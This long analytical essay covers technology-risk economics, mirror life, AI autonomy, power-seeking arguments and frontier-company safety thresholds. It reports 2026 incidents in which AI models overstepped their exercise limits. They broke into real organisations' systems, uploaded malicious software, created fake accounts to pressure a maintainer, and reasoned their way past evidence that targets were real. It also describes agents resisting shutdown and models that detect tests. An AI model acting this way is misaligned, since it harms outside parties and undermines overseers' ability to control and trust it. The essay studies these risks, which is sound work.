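Suppose a new technology would bring a gain of 10 this year. Next year everyone will learn whether it is safe or harmful. There is a 75 percent chance that it is safe, in which case it would bring a further gain of 100. If it is harmful, continued use would bring a loss of 200.

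| Choice | If it is safe | If it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 110 | −190 | 35 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Adopt now, with the ability to stop | 110 | 10 | 85 |

Adopting the technology now has a positive expected value even if the decision can't be reversed, but waiting is worth 40 more. Committing today to use the technology next year has an expected value of 25 for that year, while being free to decide next year is worth 75, so the option value is 50. Someone who adopts now gives up that option for a gain of 10. If they could stop later, they would keep the option and should start immediately.

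Waiting has this value only if people learn something. If they would still not know next year whether the technology was safe, waiting would be worth at most 25, and adopting now would be better.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that every part of the economy can use. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous misuses, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage they suffer grows as the technology becomes more capable.

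Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but every quiet year is mildly good news. Let *μ* be the current chance that a disaster will ever come, *λ* the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and *η* the chance that a sector can't switch back. When both technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should adopt the new one if:

*Q*<sub>new</sub> − *Q*<sub>old</sub> > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

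The left side is this year's gain in output. The loss on the right is a sum over all future years, with later years counting for less. Each year's loss is the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, one that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The damage is one to five times a sector's output. Solving the equations with these numbers gives the following path if no disaster occurs:

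| Year | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using a technology that improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using a technology that improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The economy should start adopting the faster-improving technology earlier than the slower one, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But it should adopt the faster one fully only after almost 60 years, compared with a little over 40 for the slower one, because the faster technology's potential damage also grows faster and a few years' delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

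Companies left to themselves would usually adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. They suggest taxing use of the technology in line with the damage others would bear, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe.

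The model's main weakness is its assumption that time alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous, however few people use it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, any harm amounts to 4 a period, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, people should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm and people could then stop, trying it is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 39 percent. Even when they can't stop, what they learn may justify some early use.

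Gans' argument is convincing for harms such as job losses or misinformation, which people can observe and then reduce. It doesn't apply to an existential catastrophe, because people would have no later chance to use what they learned. They have to learn about such a danger from tests, theory and smaller failures.

Acemoglu and Lensman also measure damage in the same units as output, so enough extra production can make up for any harm. They acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk. Their model leaves out rival countries, which might adopt the technology while one country waits. In the model, only sectors that use the technology suffer damage, but a terrorist with an open-weight AI model could harm a country whose hospitals and banks had never adopted AI. The exact figure of 40 or 60 years therefore deserves little weight. The case for starting with reversible uses is stronger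 because it doesn't depend on knowing the probability of disaster precisely.

### The warning against mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise it, and that the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria couldn't control it. It might then spread around the world and infect many species, and nobody would know how to remove it.

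They thought that making such an organism was at least a decade away. They recommended that scientists not try, and that funders not support the attempt, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had wanted to make one. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

The scientists who warned against creating mirror life objected mainly to the possible scale of the harm and the lack of any way to undo it. Uplift played little part in their case, because a careful, well-intentioned laboratory could cause the disaster through a single accident. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports their objection. Waiting seems to sacrifice little, since the most promising medical uses involve individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and which scientists can study without making a living organism.

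The evidence about mirror bacteria is indirect. Nobody has made one, so nobody has seen whether it could thrive outside a laboratory, and the most direct test would create the danger. Requiring proof of harm before a ban therefore means requiring evidence that nobody could safely collect. A more reasonable question is whether the organism's benefits justify the risk, and so far its supporters have not identified benefits that come close to doing so.

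Scientists and funders discussed the warning at several meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Since then, much of the argument has been about how much work on mirror molecules should continue. The US funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, but other countries could still fund work on them. Even so, this plan for restraint has a better chance than Leo Szilard's had in 1939, because scientists are still years from making a mirror organism. The scientists who issued the warning also opposed only mirror organisms, not other synthetic biology, so they asked very few people to give anything up.

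## Autonomy: whether the danger still needs a human attacker

A laboratory could release a mirror organism by accident, but only after people had decided to build it. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses also depend on human decisions, and governments can try to watch, deter or arrest the people involved. AI used as a tool increases what those people can do. A more autonomous AI system could start the harm itself, and measures aimed at attackers would do little to prevent that.

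### From answering to acting

Suppose a charity wants to move its records to a new computer system. A chatbot can explain how to do this or write a plan, but someone has to carry it out. An AI agent connected to the charity's computers can carry out the plan itself while a staff member approves each step. With broader permissions, it can do the whole job overnight without stopping for approval, and decide for itself how to handle errors.

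| Stage | What the system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Replies to a question and stops | What to do with the answer |
| Planning | Proposes a series of steps | Whether to follow them |
| Executing under direction | Takes steps but pauses for approval | Whether each important step goes ahead |
| Acting alone | Chooses steps, takes them and adjusts to the results | The goal, the permissions and when to stop |

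Developers can move a model from the top of this table to the bottom without making it more intelligent. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) notes how quickly people adapted GPT-4, which was not autonomous by itself, to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and use other software. The main addition is a loop in which the system takes a step, looks at the result and picks the next step. Autonomy therefore depends on a model's tools, memory and permissions as well as on the model itself.

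A system that is allowed to act alone may still fail at long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, without ever correcting a mistake, it completes the task only 37 percent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a system that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually completes them. Companies then have a good reason to stop checking every step, which leaves people fewer chances to notice when the system does something harmful.

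Even in the last row of the table, a person sets the goal. The system can still cause harm that nobody wanted, because it chooses how to reach that goal. In most accounts of an AI takeover, the system also pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

### Five dimensions of autonomous risk

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki describe five dimensions that affect what an AI system could do in the world by itself:

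- Capability is how well the system performs the relevant tasks. A narrow ability can be enough if it affects an important decision.
- Autonomy is how far the system can select and carry out actions with little human intervention.
- Access is the system's means of affecting anything outside itself, such as software tools, a bank account or a person who follows its advice.
- Persistence is how long the activity can continue, for example because the system keeps a memory or an organisation runs it every day.
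- Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how people and other systems will respond, and to change plans when something fails.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this is not a checklist. A system with little autonomy can still assist a harmful user, which is the danger that uplift trials measure. A single action can have lasting consequences even if the system runs only briefly, and an error can do great damage even if the system does no planning against human opposition. RAND, by contrast, listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction.

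The framework defines the combined potential as a function of the five dimensions but doesn't specify the function, because there are no agreed scales for measuring them. It therefore can't show that one system is twice as dangerous as another. It is more useful for finding places to intervene. For example, if a bank restricts an agent to read-only access to its accounts, the agent can no longer move money directly, even though the model is just as capable. The agent could still mislead an employee who has permission to move money.

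### The argument that capable agents may seek power

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways well-meaning developers might create a system with a goal they didn't intend. Developers train systems with rewards that only roughly represent what they want, so a system may learn to pursue the reward's literal terms. Training also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaves well in familiar circumstances may pursue a different goal in unfamiliar ones.

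In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why an unintended goal could be dangerous. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for many goals. A capable agent might therefore try to obtain them, and might resist people who wanted to switch it off, even if it were neither hostile nor conscious.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves nine other outcomes open. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a 90 percent chance that it will do better by continuing to run. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that the best strategies also tend to keep options open in some formal models of decision-making.

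Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps, all concerning the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the previous steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% |
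| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, in the region of a trillion dollars | 65% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. AI progress since then makes the first step look much more likely, but raising it to 95 percent and keeping the other figures the same would still give only about 7.5 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the third, fourth and fifth steps, which depend on how well developers can control what they build and how well everyone else can respond.

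One objection is that a system may not seek power even if power would be useful to it. The example above assumes a perfectly rational agent with a randomly chosen goal, but developers don't choose goals at random. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that Turner's results don't show that trained systems will follow the best strategies. These are good reasons to doubt that power-seeking is inevitable. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems seek power, so showing that training usually works wouldn't refute it.

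Another objection is that most tasks are too limited for an agent to benefit from gaining power. Controlling a data centre wouldn't help an agent book a flight. But extra resources can help with a limited task if it becomes difficult enough, and companies want agents for open-ended work such as running a business, where money and influence are useful throughout.

Sceptics also expect people to notice and correct bad behaviour before it becomes catastrophic. Companies lose customers if their products disobey instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect organisations to test systems on minor tasks first. An agent seeking power would also face opposition from governments, companies and probably other AI systems. These pressures should reduce the risk, but they work best if failures are visible early and the tests resemble real use. In 2026, some tests missed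 serious problems.

The six-step format can make the estimate too low if people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Even six steps at 90 percent each multiply to only 53 percent. Each of Carlsmith's figures is also a personal judgement, and he had no case to draw on of a deployed system seeking power on the scale he describes. The estimate is useful for showing where people disagree, but it shouldn't carry much weight as a forecast.

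### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's task was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target, and nobody had asked it to attack a real organisation. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run.

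In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model concluded it was on a replica of the entire internet, then stopped its attack when it realised this was wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

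Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. After further investigation, it identified two failures of alignment, meaning failures to act as the developer intended. These were biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the task's history were much more likely to judge that the system was real.

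These incidents show that an AI system can attack people without a human attacker. Someone set each exercise, but the model chose the victim. Mythos 5 also tried to obtain money to pay for a service its approach required. This is a small example of the power-seeking argument's prediction that a limited task can make extra resources useful, although the model sought the money only to finish the exercise.

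The same investigation found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore evidence about how a harm can start, but they provide little evidence about how it could become global or reach the last survivors. An agent that stops when it has solved an exercise is also much easier to contain than one with its own goals.

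Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. If so, removing access would have been enough to prevent it, even with a model just as capable and autonomous. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where users don't ask Claude to carry out cyberattacks and further safeguards apply. But its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe, which weakens the argument that routine testing will reveal dangerous agents in time.

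It is hard to say how common the behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to act this way. Internet access was deliberately enabled in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the test's 43 runs, or about 21 percent.

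### What the UK institute found

In the worst of those runs, in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Its researchers then used simulations with no internet connection to study why the model had behaved this way.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before the attack, after adding as many as 16 statements to the summary it used to track its work. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs the model continued the task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

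With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but with all 16 it still carried on attacking in every observed run. Also adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, but it attacked in the other three. That instruction was in the summary, but a real operator would usually put it in the main instructions, where it might work better.

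The most important result for judging autonomy is that a model can give a sensible answer about harm and then fail to apply the same judgement during a long task. Tests that only ask questions, including many of the nuclear crisis simulations, may therefore give a misleading picture of what an agent would do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks, but they knew too little about the training to check.

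They also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
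| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to succeed, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack more often. The newer Claude models seem more restrained, but they identified the runs as alignment tests much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of runs. Nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would remain in real use. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the results it received were fabricated.

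Anthropic got different rates when it replicated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent, compared with 1 percent or less in the British scenarios. The two teams used different tasks and counted different actions. Because the results differ so much, neither set of figures can be used to estimate how often an agent would do harm in ordinary work, but Mythos 5's rate was well above those of the newer Claude models in both.

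A low rate of attacks can still matter when many copies of a model are running. If an agent had a 0.3 percent chance of attacking an outsider on each task of a certain kind, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 independent tasks would be about 95 percent (1 − 0.997<sup>1000</sup>). One such attack would be a crime but not a catastrophe, and the studies give no evidence that a series of them would add up to a catastrophe, since each model was trying to solve a separate exercise.

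### When AI speeds up AI research

Autonomy also matters in the laboratories that build AI, because agents can do some of the research that leads to better agents, which could then speed up the next round of research. Cancer research doesn't have this feedback loop, since a better drug doesn't improve the AI that helped find it. When each generation of AI does much of the work of improving the next, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*.

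Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on two things. Let *g* be the factor by which each new generation speeds up research, and let *d* be the factor by which the next improvement becomes harder to find. If a generation takes *t* months, the next one takes:

*t* × *d*/*g*

Progress accelerates if *g* is larger than *d* and slows if *g* is smaller. The table shows five generations with invented numbers. The first takes 12 months, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast.

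| Assumption | Months for each generation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements don't get harder (*d* = 1) | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 | 31 |
| They don't get harder, but 40% of the original work can't be sped up | 12, 9.6, 8, 6.9, 6.2 | 43 |
| Each is 1.5 times as hard as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| Each is 1.8 times as hard as the last | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9 | 89 |

In the first row, the model would complete any number of generations within 36 months, which is physically impossible, so some limit must eventually apply. In the second row, work such as running experiments on a fixed supply of chips prevents any generation from taking less than 4.8 months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists similar bottlenecks, including hardware production, access to data and decisions by organisations. It also cites AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that improved some components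 used in AI training, as a useful but limited case that didn't demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

Faster AI research would also speed up other fields, where defences that need factories or treaties could fall further behind the dangers. Safety testing faces the same problem. If researchers need six months to understand how a model behaves, they can finish before the next model appears if generations are 12 months apart, but if generations are less than three months apart, at least two newer models will have appeared by the time they finish.

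### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic's models are improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

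The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks the drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, it adds 80 percent to the old pace on the main estimate, but only about 32 percent on the 1.4 estimate.

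Outsiders can't fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, which makes the assessment more credible than a company's own announcement. But other researchers can't tell whether they would have interpreted the redacted evidence the same way.

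AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the actual finding was narrower. METR's measure covers tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may not carry over to messier work, such as deciding which research questions are worth asking. If people remain much better than AI at choosing questions, their time could limit how fast research moves.

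A faster pace also doesn't prove that the acceleration compounds. Tools that made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving would produce the same doubling. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure the pace repeatedly and see whether newer models kept raising it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. This result depends heavily on whether the acceleration does compound, as the table of generations shows.

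The evidence against a slowdown has grown stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone. His timeline extends a trend that METR measured with wide uncertainty. His prediction that everyone would die needs a separate argument about what the resulting systems would do, which METR's data on research speed don't provide.

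In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Faster AI research makes AI a more powerful accelerant and leaves people less time to prepare. For AI to become the direct cause of an existential catastrophe, that research would also have to produce a system that people could not stop and that pursued harmful aims on a far larger scale than the agents in the 2026 incidents.

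## How companies and laws combine the criteria

Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is one of many published tests of when an AI model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these tests combine some form of uplift, scale, irreversibility and autonomy. Their thresholds vary widely, and nearly all are far below extinction.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the abilities that the company tracks most closely. An ability has to meet all five:

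- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: the company can run tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: people could not achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI. The example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021.
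- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not avoid it because no feasible remedy exists.

"Severe" is a criterion of scale. "Net new" is a criterion of uplift, but it also covers some acceleration, because an outcome counts even if AI only makes it cheaper. "Instantaneous or irremediable" is looser than irreversibility, because a sudden cyberattack could meet it even if engineers repaired all the damage within a month. A slow loss of human influence would meet it only if people had no feasible way to regain that influence, and even then it might fail the measurability criterion.

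Autonomy can count towards a capability threshold, although it isn't one of the five criteria. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and gives each a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the technical work without human intervention.

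OpenAI won't release a model it rates High without strong safeguards. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and the company promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. It associates the Critical biological threshold with millions of deaths, which would be a global catastrophe but amount to around a thousandth of humanity.

### Where nuclear risk went

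OpenAI places nuclear weapons in its "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet track with thresholds, rather than on its main list. The nuclear category covers a model that could enable a nuclear threat, or significantly speed up its development, while the work remained undetected. OpenAI plans to respond by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains why nuclear weapons are not on the company's main list of dangers. Much of the necessary expertise is classified, and a weapons programme also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, so the company thinks nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Nuclear weapons plainly meet the criterion of severity, but the danger is hard to measure. The main list therefore shows which dangers OpenAI is ready to test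 for, rather than which are worst.

A company can reasonably organise its own work that way. But the category is also limited to making or acquiring weapons. The evidence suggests that nuclear danger comes at least as much from states that already have nuclear weapons. AI could give their leaders a false warning of attack, or less time to check one. OpenAI has no capability threshold for this danger, and testing a model would be a poor way to detect it because it depends on how a government uses the model.

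### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The May document explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now works with two definitions. Its own threshold for severe harm is harm to thousands of people, while the legal document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

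In 2025 OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). European rules require developers to assess harmful manipulation, so the legal document also includes it as one of four risk categories, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better against it than tests beforehand.

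OpenAI defines three tiers for loss of control. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide its actions so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. This is the closest OpenAI comes to describing an AI that could directly cause an existential catastrophe. It calls most of these tiers exploratory.

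The Critical threshold had its first real trial that summer, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and OpenAI separately found signs that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, putting its largest planned training run on hold, and tightening the isolation of its research systems.

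OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring had not covered the model that broke out because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If developers misjudge which models are close to a threshold, the threshold won't trigger safeguards when it should.

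OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI later released the model with stronger safeguards. The promise to halt development therefore led to a few weeks of partial pauses. This is consistent with the promise's wording, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But it means OpenAI was working out its standard for a Critical model after it suspected it had one, when every week of delay was expensive.

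OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through staff use to public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. These changes affect how OpenAI contains its models more than which dangers it tracks. But they address autonomy better than a rule that applies only at release, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

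### Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI credits Meta with partly inspiring its five criteria. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from early 2025, started from outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A model counted as a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario leading to such an outcome. Read literally, this is a very demanding form of uplift, because if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would meet it.

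In April 2026, Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as more rigorous. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not nuclear weapons. The original covered only chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, so Meta's rules now include a danger that needs no human attacker.

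Google DeepMind sets what it calls critical capability levels by working out the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* had separate levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. A level defined this way is a cautious warning, because a model can have all the necessary abilities and still do no harm if attackers lack materials or developers keep control.

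In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) to say it was introducing "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. The same objection applies to most company frameworks. METR compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all twelve had accountability provisions, but only eight described conditions for halting development.

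### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets different thresholds for existing and new types of chemical and biological weapons. For existing types, a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". For new types, it crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could then do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

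The two thresholds correspond to the difference between novices and trained scientists in the uplift trials. Many more people could attempt an attack with a known weapon, but a new one might do more harm. Anthropic's threshold for a new weapon is an event at least comparable to COVID-19. The threshold was higher in February, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about.

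Turning such wording into a test is difficult. For known weapons, Anthropic once used a planning trial in which people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and it set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times that score, or 70 percent. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, so the result couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

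Because the mark was a ratio, a high score in the internet group could also have made it impossible to reach. If that group had scored 40 percent, even a perfect score with AI would have been only 2.5 times as high, so no model could have reached the mark. Anthropic has since moved away from fixed tests towards written arguments that a model is safe. These arguments can include more evidence, but outsiders may find it harder to tell when a company has broken its own rule.

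### Sabotage and faster research

Two other thresholds in Anthropic's policy bear more directly on whether AI itself is an existential risk. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could use sabotage to make a global catastrophe much more likely, irreversibly, for example by distorting safety research on their successors. This is a test for a risk factor, and it combines autonomy with irreversibility. In the February report, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half. If that chance were 2 percent, sabotage that raised it to 3 percent would qualify, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

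The other threshold concerns AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic measures only AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI's overall abilities are improving twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate is equivalent to 81 times as much (9<sup>2</sup>), because it contains two years of progress.

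The policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher. It requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would not meet that speed requirement.

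Both companies make an exception here to the rule that acceleration alone isn't enough. This is reasonable because faster AI research can speed up further research and leaves less time to check each new model. This kind of threshold identifies a period in which other dangers could arrive quickly, though it doesn't show what the resulting AI would do.

Anthropic also separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit alone to the stricter industry-wide measures, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. OpenAI, too, may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Leo Szilard's plan for secrecy failed in 1939 for a similar reason. The risk that others won't show the same restraint is a strong argument for putting the most important thresholds in law.

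### How Karnofsky chose tripwires

Companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they had picked them. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, tried to supply a method. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls an ability a "tripwire" if a model that has it would need strong and possibly costly safeguards. He looks for abilities that meet five conditions:

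1. There is a plausible account of how the ability would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could be hard, so people need to prepare in advance.
3. Without safeguards, the possible damage is very high.
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The ability might emerge fairly soon.

His threshold for damage is a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. He gives no percentages, but the two thresholds can be equivalent. For example, a 50 percent chance of losing $10 billion and a 5 percent chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected cost of $5 billion. He thinks that, in principle, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications.

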